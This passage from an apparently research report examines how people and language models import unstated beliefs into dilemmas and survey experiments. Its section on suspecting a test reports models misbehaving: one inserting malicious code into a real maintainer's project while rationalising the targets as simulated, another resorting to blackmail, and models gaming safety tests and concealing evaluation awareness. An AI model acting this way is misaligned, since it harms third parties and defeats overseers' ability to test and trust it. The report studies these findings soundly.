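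People can also accept every detail of the story and still condemn Julie and Mark for what could have happened, just as we blame a drunk driver who gets home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, applied this idea to a version in which Julie and Mark are first cousins. They asked 238 people how likely it was that the behaviour could have had harmful consequences, and then how wrong it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.42 for a story about a laboratory assistant who takes home part of a donated corpse and eats it.

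In a later experiment by Stanley and colleagues, disgust correlated more strongly with wrongness than perceived risk did (0.80 against 0.61 for the cousins), so these figures don't rule out Haidt's explanation. But they do show that removing actual harm from a story does not remove every consideration about harm. Readers who are told that all went well still estimate for themselves how risky the act was. They also fill in much else that a scenario leaves unstated, as survey researchers have found with political vignettes.

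### Passing a comprehension test

Testing whether participants have understood the scenario may not avoid these problems, because research on free will suggests that the usual tests are too easy.

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together necessitate everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could still have free will if this were true, and some philosophers have claimed that most ordinary people agree. In a study from the mid-2000s, participants read about a supercomputer that uses the laws of nature and the state of the world to predict everything that will happen. Before a man called Jeremy is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank, and he does. Most participants (76%) said that he robbed it of his own free will.

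Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues used this story in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, along with another in which the same universe starts again and again and always unfolds identically. About 93% of participants passed a comprehension test that asked whether, according to the scenario, the computer could deduce exactly what would happen. The researchers also asked for the chance that Jeremy would act differently from the prediction. The scenario implies that there is none, but half of the participants who read about a particular act gave a chance above zero, as did 64% of those who read a more abstract version.

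Nadelhoffer and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding to a story. Importing fills a gap in the text without contradicting it, while intruding misrepresents what the text states. This report calls the beliefs that result from either one "imported beliefs". A participant who gives Jeremy a 10% chance of staying at home is intruding, because they are applying an ordinary belief about human choice that the story excludes. The participant can repeat the stipulation correctly and still not apply it when judging Jeremy.

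For stories about a particular act, 52% of the people who gave a chance above zero attributed free will, compared with 27% of those who gave zero. When Nadelhoffer and colleagues looked only at stories about human beings and only at participants who gave zero, 39% attributed free will, so the apparent majority for compatibilism in the original finding disappeared.

A compatibilist could reply that these participants had not misread the scenario. They may have used "a chance" to mean that Jeremy would have acted differently if the past had been different, which is consistent with determinism. Nadelhoffer and colleagues answer that a chance in this sense would exist for every event, and for robots as much as for people. But when they replaced Jeremy with a robot, participants rated a departure from the prediction as less likely. This makes the compatibilist reading less plausible, although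 it may still be right for some participants.

People also make the opposite mistake and take determinism to exclude much more than it does. They think that a person's beliefs and values would have no effect on what the person does, an error researchers call bypassing. Determinism does not imply this, since beliefs and values can be among the causes. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe, 2025) reports that people who say this about human beings in a deterministic universe still say that a computer's output there would depend on its data and code. In a comment under Knobe's post, the researcher Sam Murray describes participants who made several mistakes at once. They agreed that it makes no sense to call the act the person's own choice, that the person would do it no matter what, and that there was a slight chance of the person choosing otherwise with everything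 beforehand exactly the same.

Because intrusion and bypassing push judgments about free will in opposite directions, removing only one of them can introduce bias. A good comprehension test therefore covers the consequences of a stipulation as well as its wording, and can detect errors in both directions. In the footbridge case, a researcher could ask how many people will be alive at the end if you push the man, and how many if you don't, instead of asking whether the text states that his body will stop the trolley.

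### Does the belief merely justify the choice?

If people who refuse to push also say that pushing wouldn't work, the doubt may have caused the refusal, or it may be an excuse they came up with afterwards.

Shou and Song tested in two ways whether these doubts were only excuses. They asked some participants for the probabilities before the choice instead of after it. They gave others a third option in which nobody would die, such as braking in time or keeping the gangster talking until the police arrive, and about nine in ten took it. These people had no reason to defend either of the original options, so their probability ratings for those options should have been different if the doubts were only excuses. Their ratings were about the same, as were those of the people who gave probabilities first.

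Adding a third option might itself change the probability ratings, because people tend to divide probability among the possibilities they are shown. When Shou and colleagues repeated the test with four dilemmas, they therefore added a comparison condition with a third option nobody would want, such as spreading toxic fumes through an entire hospital. People in this condition still had to choose, in effect, between the original two options, so they had the same motive to justify themselves as before, but they had three options to consider. The probability ratings again did not differ significantly between conditions.

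The third option removes the need to defend a choice, but it doesn't change a person's attitude to the act. Someone who finds it horrible to push a man off a cliff may think no good could come of it, even if they don't have to choose. Royzman and colleagues accept that something like this may have happened with Julie and Mark, since other research suggests that people quickly infer harm from wrongdoing. The weeks between their surveys would not prevent this, because a student who thinks incest is wrong in September will probably still think so in October. Royzman and colleagues argue that a belief acquired this way is still sincere and still gives the person a reason.

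That is a fair reply to Haidt, who claimed that people had no reasons. But it makes beliefs harder to separate from values, because it means that a value can change the measured belief. Nadelhoffer and colleagues report such a pattern. When they replaced the robot with a human, people attributed more free will to the agent and thought it more likely to act differently. Their statistical analysis is consistent with the judgment about free will changing the belief about how likely a different act was, but not with the reverse. However, they measured both at the same time, so the evidence for that order is only indirect.

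### Excluding, adjusting and asking

Once researchers know who doubts a stipulation, they can exclude those people. The remaining participants at least say they accept the scenario, but there may be few of them. In the study of 18 dilemmas, 35 of the 84 participants were certain that the five would survive in the switch case, and only 9 were certain in the footbridge case. Comparing the answers of the 35 with those of the 9 would also mean comparing two differently selected groups.

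Excluding people who doubt a scenario may also leave a group with unusual values. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, students who accepted that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed were more likely to think that harmless acts can't be wrong. Excluding the doubters would therefore have left a more permissive group, and a researcher could mistake its permissiveness for an effect of believing the story.

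Shou and colleagues recommend keeping all participants and adjusting for their beliefs by including their probability ratings in the analysis, alongside the features of the dilemma. How well this works depends on how well the ratings measure belief. The ratings clustered at 50%, which for some people may have meant "I have no idea". Adjusting for noisy ratings removes only part of the effect of belief, and the rest can be mistaken for an effect of values. If a person's values have influenced their beliefs, the adjustment also removes some of the effect of values.

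Asking about beliefs could also change them. Stanley and colleagues had some participants read three ways the cousins' behaviour could have caused harm, such as a failure of contraception. Others read three harmless ways things could have been different, such as the trip being to Switzerland. The average wrongness rating on a seven-point scale was 5.04 in the first group and 4.57 in the second. But a list of possible harms is more suggestive than a neutral request for a probability. When Shou and Song put their probability questions first, the share choosing to sacrifice the one rose from 70% to 77% in the car dilemma and from 39% to 43% in the hostage dilemma. Neither increase was statistically significant, but with roughly 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

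A researcher can avoid the problem by asking one group of people about their beliefs and another about their choices, as Royzman and colleagues did when they first measured how believable the story was. But then the researcher can't match anyone's choice with that same person's belief. A researcher can ask a language model each question in a new conversation and still be questioning the same model.

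### When the imported belief is the finding

Most of these methods treat an imported belief as a fault in the experiment, and Knobe objects to this. He argues that if people think nobody in a deterministic universe could resist a craving for ice cream, that is their view of determinism, and researchers should try to explain it. Rewriting the story until people give more sensible answers would make it a less accurate measure of their views. He compares this with a survey on abortion in which some respondents say that the soul of an aborted fetus goes to hell. Even researchers who are sure this is false shouldn't redesign the survey to stop people from saying it.

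Murray takes the contradictory answers he describes as a sign that people who haven't studied philosophy may have no concept of determinism, in which case there is no ordinary view to discover. But Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, and notes that he would say the same about the trolley problem. They agree that changing the materials would not help. Murray concedes that inconsistent answers alone can't show which of them is right, because people can contradict themselves about concepts they do have.

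Knobe's argument is convincing when a researcher wants to know what people think about a subject. Someone studying attitudes to incest should want to know that people expect it to damage families, since this may be much of why they condemn it. Excluding everyone who expects damage would leave only judgments about harmless incest, which few people believe exists. The argument is weaker when the researcher wants to know how much weight someone gives to killing, because a refusal based on doubt that the rescue would work is no evidence of that weight.

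## Whether language models accept a scenario's stipulations

Like many people who read the footbridge case, a language model might doubt that pushing the man would stop the trolley. It might also look for a third option, such as shouting a warning to the five, even though the scenario allows only pushing him or doing nothing. Or it might suspect that nobody is in danger and that a researcher is testing it. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, though mostly with tasks other than moral dilemmas.

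### Premises that contradict what a model knows

Logic puzzles are a convenient way to test whether a model can reason from a false premise, because they have correct answers. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) generated 1,800 puzzles from nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. A puzzle might give the premises "If all felines are cats, then all cats are Siamese" and "All felines are cats", then ask whether it follows that all cats are Siamese. It does, although the conclusion is false. Half the arguments were valid and half the conclusions were true in the real world, so a model could not do well by relying on what it knew about the categories.

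Joishy and colleagues gave these puzzles and five existing sets of problems to 11 models. The models averaged 72% accuracy when the facts agreed with the logic and 58% when they conflicted, even though the prompts instructed them to reason only from the premises. Making the arguments longer barely changed this gap, so the models were probably not just losing track of the steps. The gap depended more on the form of the argument. It was small for "if A then B; A; therefore B", but exceeded 30 percentage points for "A or B; not A; therefore B".

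Joishy and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure of belief inhibition, meaning the models can do the logic but can't suppress their real-world knowledge while doing it. In their remedy, "Flag & Reason", they first ask the model whether a statement is true in the real world, then ask it to solve the puzzle in a separate turn. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. When they combined the two requests in a single prompt, the benefit disappeared. They take this as evidence that a model has to flag the conflict separately before it can set its knowledge aside, though the extra turn might also help just by giving the model more text to work with.

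Language models also seem to represent validity and plausibility in similar ways internally. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studied ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families and measured how much a conclusion's plausibility affects their judgments about validity. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that plausibility fully determines the answer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.348 when it answered immediately. It correctly labelled as valid every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one.

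A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's activations for arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could change its verdict on validity, so the overlap affects the model's answers.

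If a model represents "this follows from the premises" much like "this is true", it may also have trouble separating "the shove works in this story" from "the shove would work". But this extrapolates from syllogisms about dogs and cats, and the effect shrinks when models reason before they answer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the Qwen 2.5 model's score to 0.096. It reduced the score of a Qwen 3 model, trained by its developer to reason at length, from 0.213 to 0.014. The effect of reasoning is a weaker objection to the 14-point gap that Joishy and colleagues found, because their models were already reasoning step by step.

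Both experiments used models that are now old. One tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and the other tested ten Qwen and Gemma models with up to 32 billion parameters. Earlier work gave some reason to expect the problem to grow as models learned more. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, gave models passages that assigned famous people to the wrong country, and found that models with better factual recall often had more trouble following the passage. The results for step-by-step reasoning point the other way, and today's leading models reason far better than any of these, so they can probably solve puzzles about flying pigs. Dilemmas are a different kind of test, because a model that accepts the premise may have to endorse a killing as well as draw a logical conclusion.

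### When the options change

Most dilemmas stipulate what the respondent can do as well as what will happen. Foot's tram driver, for example, can only choose between two tracks. A model that replies "I would shout to the workmen" has rejected that stipulation, even if it accepts the rest of the story.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied what happens when the researcher adds the options instead. They took 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face, and added a compromise and a reframed option to each. The compromise kept something that mattered on each side of the conflict, while the reframed option changed the conflict itself, for example by bringing in somebody the dilemma had overlooked. Fifteen models and a group of people chose from two options in one setting and from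 four in the other. To limit the effect of order and wording, the researchers shuffled the options and gave each model five versions of the prompt.

People and most of the models chose the compromise more often than any other option. In the dilemmas drawn from films that concerned safety and security, however, respondents rarely chose either of the new options. If that holds more widely, adding options may matter less in dilemmas about life and death, such as the trolley cases.

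The values the researchers inferred also changed. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label each chosen option with the values it expressed. When the new options were available in the film dilemmas, wisdom's share of the values rose by 5.8 percentage points among people and by 5.2 to 8.6 points among seven leading models. Freedom's share fell by 0.8 points among people and by 4.4 to 7.5 points among the models.

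The same models answered both times, so these shifts don't mean that their values changed. A compromise may express wisdom more often than either original option does, so more choices get the wisdom label when a compromise is available. A profile of a model's values based on two-option dilemmas therefore depends partly on which options the researcher wrote.

Who wrote the new options also seemed to matter. Models chose a new option 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% when GPT-5 had, while human participants did so about equally often (60% and 62%). The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the dilemmas may explain some of the difference. Still, researchers who use one model to write options for testing others should be wary of this possible effect.

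This experiment doesn't show how often models reject a two-option stipulation on their own, because Choi and colleagues supplied the alternatives and their dilemmas never stated that the original two options were the only ones possible. A researcher could measure this by stating that only the two options are possible, letting the model answer freely, and counting the replies that propose something else.

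### Suspecting a test

Models often suspect that a researcher has invented their situation. The evidence comes mainly from safety tests that give a model a chance to misbehave while it works on a task. Until recently, mostly American models showed this suspicion, but Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. While reasoning about one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional.

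It is hard to measure how often a model has this suspicion. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project. The project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model called the people it was attacking "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, followed this up with 100 simulated tasks. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it said in 45% of its answers that the task was such a test.

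Neither figure is the true rate of suspicion, because a model can suspect a test without writing so, and asking it about a task's purpose may prompt the suspicion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

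The suspicion can distort results in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness, where a model thinks its surroundings are artificial, from evaluation awareness, where it thinks somebody is testing its behavior. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may misbehave more than it would in real use, while one that thinks it is being tested may misbehave less. Similarly, a model might push the man because he is fictional, or decline because it thinks the researcher wants to see whether it endorses killing.

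In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail, then sorted the runs by whether the model had said the situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed much more often when it had said the situation was real.

This is only a correlation, because each run's group depended on what the model said, not on anything the researchers varied. Thinking that the situation was real may have made blackmail more likely, but some other feature of a run, such as how carefully the model reasoned, could have affected both what it said and what it did. The model might also have chosen an action first and then described the situation to suit it.

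Mythos 5 seems to have done something like that. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as it got further into the task, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence did not support this. For instance, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI, but many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

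To find out whether suspicion of a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that suspicion, for example by weakening the internal features associated with it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed features related to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Anthropic later ran a similar experiment on Opus 4.6. According to its report on that model, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one such direction moderately increased misbehaviour, while random directions had much smaller effects. This comparison makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. However, a feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice that an action is wrong, in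 which case suppressing it would weaken that ability as well as the suspicion of a test.

A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tried this at OpenAI and found no significant change. But models' results improved when they were told the test's correct purpose and worsened when they were told an incorrect one. All six models in the study also behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good. The models that most often misidentified a test's purpose had the largest gaps between test and real-use behavior.

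This could explain a result that seems to conflict with theirs. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the line added, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only fell from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the test measures, and Fable 5.2 may have been better at taking the hint. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and one task isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

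A model's answer to a dilemma may depend more on its guess about what the researcher is measuring than on whether it suspects a test. A model that recognises the trolley problem as a standard question may still answer differently depending on whether it takes the researcher to be studying utilitarian reasoning or checking for a willingness to endorse violence.

### Doubting the story and doubting its premises

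Doubting that a scenario is real is different from rejecting its premises. A model can be sure that the footbridge story is invented and still accept, as a philosophy student normally would, that in the story the man's body stops the trolley. It can also believe that a user really is standing on a footbridge but reject the user's claim that pushing the man would save anyone.

The formula for the break-even number shows why this matters. Let r be the weight the model gives to the outcomes, from 1 if it treats the people as real down to 0 if it treats them as having no importance. Both the lives saved and the killing shrink by the same factor, so

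log-odds of pushing = d + r × (N × p − w) / t,

and the break-even number becomes

N* = (w − d × t / r) / p.

A model that accepts that the rescue will work (p = 1), counts the killing as ten lives and has no refusal norm (d = 0) breaks even at ten lives. If it doubts that the rescue will work and p falls to 0.5, the break-even number doubles to 20. If it instead doubts that the people are real and r falls to 0.5, its choices become more random but the break-even number stays at ten, because the doubt reduces the gain from the rescue and the loss from the killing by the same proportion.

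A refusal norm changes this. Suppose the killing counts as only one life and the norm adds the equivalent of nine more (w = 1, d × t = −9), which again gives a break-even number of ten. Halving r now raises it to 19, since more lives are needed to outweigh a norm that applies even in fiction. A model's suspicions might also change d directly, if it adjusts its default answer to suit what it thinks the researcher is measuring, and the break-even number could then rise or fall.

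### Checking what a model believes about a scenario

A researcher can check whether a model accepts a scenario by asking it how probable each stipulation is, much as Shou and Song asked people. The footbridge case needs at least four questions.

| Stipulation | Question, to be answered from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| The shove will save the five | If you push the man, how likely is it that all five survive? |
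| The shove will kill the man | If you push him, how likely is it that he dies? |
| The five will otherwise die | If you do nothing, how likely is it that all five die? |
| Nothing else can save them | How likely is it that some other action would save the five? |

Each question should go in a new conversation that contains the scenario but not the model's choice. Otherwise the model may give a probability that justifies what it has already said, as Mythos 5 seems to have done with the maintainer. Asking about beliefs before the choice in the same conversation may affect the choice, because the "Flag & Reason" experiment shows that asking whether a statement is true can change how a model reasons afterwards. A researcher might use such a question to get the model to accept the stipulations, but it would then be part of the treatment rather than a neutral measurement.

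The researcher should also ask each question both about the story and about real life. If a model answers 100% for the story and 5% for real life, it has at least distinguished the two. If it answers 40% for both, it has probably rejected the premise. The researcher can also check for consistency by reversing a question, since the chance that all five survive and the chance that at least one dies should add up to 100%. The switch case is a useful comparison, because a model that gives every rescue the same low probability is not reacting to the implausibility of this one.

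The answers will vary, which affects what the researcher can conclude. Suppose a model breaks even at ten lives (N*), and its average estimate of the probability that the shove will work (p) ranges from 60% to 95% depending on the wording. Because N* × p = w − d × t, the killing and the norm together would count for between 6 and 9.5 lives. The researcher should ask separately whether the model thinks the situation is real and what it thinks the researcher wants to find out.

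None of the experiments described above included this check for a moral dilemma. Joishy and colleagues and Bertolazzi and colleagues used logic puzzles, Choi and colleagues recorded choices but not beliefs about the outcomes, and the safety tests involved agents working on long tasks. Himmelreich came closer by asking for the number of deaths along with a yes-or-no answer in the trolley prompts, but a model that gives both in one reply can adjust either one to match the other.

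Even consistent answers may not reveal what a model acts on. Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the point just before its attack and edited its notes to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models the researchers tested also attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that this would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

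## How unstated facts are filled in

Even a respondent who accepts every stated fact in a scenario has to fill in unstated ones, and what they assume can depend on the feature the researcher is studying. Suppose a researcher changes a patient's age from 30 to 70 to test whether a language model gives weight to age. The model may also assume that the older patient is frailer and has fewer years left to live. Either assumption could change its answer, even if it gives no weight to age itself.

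### Information equivalence

Political scientists have met this problem in surveys about war. According to the theory of the democratic peace, democracies rarely fight one another, perhaps because their citizens object to it. To test this explanation, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described a country that was developing nuclear weapons, told some respondents it was a democracy and others it was not, and asked whether they would support attacking it. But as Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), calling a country a democracy also changes where people think it is. Real democracies are more likely than other countries to be European, rich and allied with the United States. A respondent may oppose the attack because they are picturing an ally.

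Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they differ, in the respondent's mind, only in the feature the researcher changed. Let Z be 1 if the text calls the country a democracy and 0 if it doesn't, and let Bᵢ stand for respondent i's beliefs about the country's background, such as its location. The condition is then

Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every respondent i.

Random assignment makes the two groups of respondents alike on average, but the groups may still imagine different countries. If they do, the difference between their answers may not show how much democracy matters to them, or even in which direction.

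Dafoe and colleagues predict which beliefs will shift by imagining a respondent who knows roughly how the world is and updates rationally. On learning that a country is a democracy, this respondent will revise their beliefs about anything that is correlated with democracy. A researcher can check for such shifts with a placebo test, which asks about a fact that the changed feature could not have affected. Becoming a democracy doesn't move a country to another continent, so if respondents who read different versions give different answers about its location, the versions are not information equivalent.

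Inferences about unstated facts sometimes don't matter. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015), an earlier draft by Dafoe and colleagues, distinguishes the effect of describing a country as a democracy from the effect of its being one. A speechwriter may care only about the effect of the description, which includes whatever the audience infers from the word "democracy".

### Three versions of one crisis

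In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues gave each of 3,080 Americans one of three versions of the nuclear scenario. The bare version included little beyond whether the country was a democracy. Another added details about the country's military strength, trade and alliances.

The remaining version used an "embedded natural experiment", a story in which chance decides whether the feature is present. The country was a fragile democracy, and only its popular president was preventing a military coup. An army officer shot the president. Some respondents read that the bullet hit him in the head and killed him, after which the army took power. Others read that it hit his shoulder, and that he and the democracy survived. Where the bullet lands is unrelated to the country's religion or oil reserves, so a rational reader should picture the same country either way.

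Dafoe and colleagues asked placebo questions about ten characteristics of the country, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. They asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, so that respondents would not report consequences of its present government. With the bare version, answers about all ten characteristics differed significantly depending on whether the country was described as a democracy. Adding details reduced the differences for alliances, trade and closely related matters such as joint military exercises, but left large differences in region, wealth, religion, race and oil. The shooting story worked best by far. It balanced beliefs about alliances and trade better than stating those details did, but it changed beliefs about whether the country was a democracy nearly as much as the other versions did.

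They also told some respondents that the situation was general and not about any country in the news. This made no noticeable difference.

Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in all three versions, so the original conclusion held. A result can be correct even when unequal background beliefs make it untrustworthy.

Respondents can still infer unstated facts when a story leaves the outcome to chance. In a study of whether subsidised childcare makes people readier to accept a demanding promotion, respondents read that they had won or lost a lottery for places at their firm's nursery. Winners and losers still formed different impressions of the firm, though the difference was smaller than when the text only said whether the firm subsidised childcare. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that, because the text never gave the odds, losers inferred that there were few places and winners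 that there were many. The shooting story had a different weakness, because people might sympathise with a president who had survived an assassination attempt. The researchers therefore wrote a reversed story in which a dictator's death led to democracy, and got a similar result.

### Fixing one belief

A scenario cannot assign every feature at random. Dafoe and colleagues find it hard to imagine a story in which someone's race is random and everything else about them stays the same. For such cases, they discuss the alternative of stating the fact that respondents would otherwise infer and seeing how much of the effect remains.

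Suppose, for illustration, that Democratic voters favour a black nominee for the Supreme Court over a white one by 10 percentage points when they don't know either nominee's party, and by 4 points when they know that both are Republicans. The 4 points are the effect of race with party held fixed. The rest is the part that fixing party has removed:

effect removed = total effect − effect with the belief fixed = 10 − 4 = 6 points.

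The 6 points may come from voters guessing that the black nominee was a Democrat, from race mattering less to these voters when the nominee is a Republican, or from both. This comparison can't separate the two effects. Fixing the party at "Democrat" might also give a different figure. If some voters don't believe what the profile says about party, part of their original guess remains, so the effect removed will tend to understate the role of party.

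### Taste or belief in discrimination

Economists face a similar ambiguity when they study discrimination. An employer who avoids hiring women may dislike working with them (taste-based discrimination) or expect them to be less productive (statistical discrimination). Researchers usually decide between these explanations by comparing the productivity of men and women. If it is equal, they conclude that the employer's motive is dislike.

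Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) object in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that the employer may be wrong about the groups. The usual test assumes that the employer's beliefs are accurate, an assumption much like the rational expectations that Manski criticised. Of the 105 empirical papers on discrimination they reviewed, 49 tried to distinguish taste from belief, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

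In their model, an employer sees an applicant's test score, which is a noisy measure of productivity, and combines it with the average they expect from the applicant's group. The lowest score that gets someone hired is

minimum score = u + k × (u − μ),

where u is the lowest expected productivity the employer will accept, μ is the average they believe the group has, and k is how heavily they rely on that average relative to the score. Let k be 0.25. An employer who accepts 6 and believes that men average 5 will require a score of 6.25 from men. Suppose the same employer requires 6.75 from women. They may hold women to the same standard but believe that women average only 3. Or they may believe that women average 5, as men do, but hold them to a standard of 6.4. The hiring decisions are identical. If women in fact average 4.5, a researcher who assumes accurate beliefs will calculate a standard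 of 6.3, which is wrong in both cases.

More information about each applicant can distinguish the two explanations. If each applicant has two independent scores of the same kind, k falls to 0.125. The average score required of women then falls to about 6.38 if the employer underrates them, but only to about 6.58 if the employer holds them to a higher standard.

Bohren and colleagues also tested this with people, asking 577 participants to act as employers and offer wages to workers who had taken a 50-question maths test. The employers saw each worker's age, gender and country, but not the score. On average they offered Americans 30.7 cents and Indians 32.9 cents, even though the Americans had done slightly better. Under the usual test, this gap would count as a dislike of Americans. But when asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse, and this mistake accounted for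 most of the gap.

The researchers then told the employers the true averages and had them make offers to ten more workers. The offers moved in the direction the correction implied. Bohren and colleagues argue that employers whose stated beliefs were a cover for dislike would not have changed their offers. This is plausible, although some employers may have taken the figures as a hint about how they were supposed to bid.

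### Inferences by language models

Language models also infer background facts from a feature that a researcher has changed. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal price. When asked to fill in other facts, the model gave a higher price for the shopper's previous visit when today's price was higher, even though today's price could not have affected the earlier one. The simulated shoppers also bought less at very low prices than at moderate ones, whereas real people bought less as the price rose.

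Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, gave models a person's age and sex to play, showed that person one of two leading statements, and then asked about fixed traits such as race and citizenship. To compare the answers, they used the total variation distance,

½ × Σ |share giving an answer after statement 1 − share giving it after statement 2|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the two sets of answers are distributed identically and 1 if they have nothing in common. Lin and colleagues found substantial distances in most of the models, so the statement had changed who the model was playing. Chance alone produces some distance in any finite sample, so it helps to compare two batches of replies to the same statement as a baseline.

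In both studies, the model played the person whose traits shifted. In a dilemma, it judges other people, so this evidence is indirect. But the model has to construct a patient from a few words, much as it had to construct a shopper.

### A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old

In a constructed example, a hospital has one heart implant and two patients, aged 30 and 70, who will both die within days without it. A model gives the implant to the 30-year-old in 90 of 100 replies, with the order of the patients shuffled.

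A model that gives an implant to the younger of two patients may not value youth itself. Suppose it believes that the implant would save the younger patient with a probability of 90% and the older one with a probability of 60%, and that they would then live for another 50 and 15 years respectively. It would choose the younger patient whether it aimed to maximize the expected number of lives saved (0.9 against 0.6) or the expected years of life saved (0.9 × 50 = 45 against 0.6 × 15 = 9).

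The researcher can state one or both of these facts, which makes four versions.

| Version | What the text adds |
|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing |
| Odds stated | The implant saves 80% of patients at either age |
| Years stated | Its battery lasts ten years and nobody can replace it; either patient, if saved, will live exactly that long |
| Both stated | Both of the above |

The battery gives both patients the same number of remaining years without implying that the 30-year-old has an unexplained illness. If 85% of answers choose the younger patient when only the odds are stated, and 60% do when only the years are stated, beliefs about remaining years probably explain most of the preference for the younger patient.

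In new conversations, the researcher then asks what the model believes about each patient. Two questions check the stated facts by asking how likely the patient is to survive with the implant and for how many years. Others are placebo questions about facts the text leaves out. They ask whether the patient has young children, has any other serious illness, or would want the implant. Age does affect some of these facts, so the questions about them aren't strict placebos the way a question about a country's location is. The researcher has to decide whether "caring about youth" includes caring about people who probably have small children. If it doesn't, the text also needs to specify whether each patient has small children.

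The main patterns, comparing the bare version with the one that states both facts, would mean the following.

| Share choosing the younger patient | Beliefs when both facts are stated | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 50% | Same odds and years for both patients | Assumed odds or years explained the preference |
| 90%, then 90% | Same odds and years, and no other differences | The model gives weight to youth, or to how long someone has already lived |
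| 90%, then 90% | Better odds or more years for the younger patient | The model has not accepted the stated facts, so its value remains unknown |
| 90%, then 90% | Same odds and years, but only the younger patient has small children | The preference may be for parents |
| 90%, then 70% | Same odds and years, and no other differences | Assumed odds or years explained part of it, and youth may explain the rest |

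An even split could have other explanations. Stating that the patients differ only in age may make the question resemble a request to discriminate, and a refusal norm could push the model towards choosing at random. The share choosing the younger patient might also fall because of an interaction, like the one in the example of the nominees. A model might value youth only because a young person can still have a full adult life. If the battery runs out after ten years, neither patient can have one, so fixing the years removes the preference even though it came partly from a value. Changing the battery's life to 15 or 20 years would help test this.

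A lottery can assign how many years of life a patient would gain, though not the patient's age. The researcher could make both patients 50, say that a coin toss matched one with a ten-year battery and the other with a 20-year battery, and ask which of them should have the operation. This measures how much weight the model gives to years of life, which the researcher needs to know before estimating any exchange rate between younger and older lives.

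Even if beliefs explain the preference, they may be inaccurate. Suppose 70-year-olds with this implant live for another 15 years on average and the model assumes five. Its recommendations will be unfair to older patients even though it doesn't value them less. The developer should correct the figure, as Bohren and colleagues did for the employers in their study, because training the model to value older people more would not fix the wrong estimate.

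### Models with different pictures of the world

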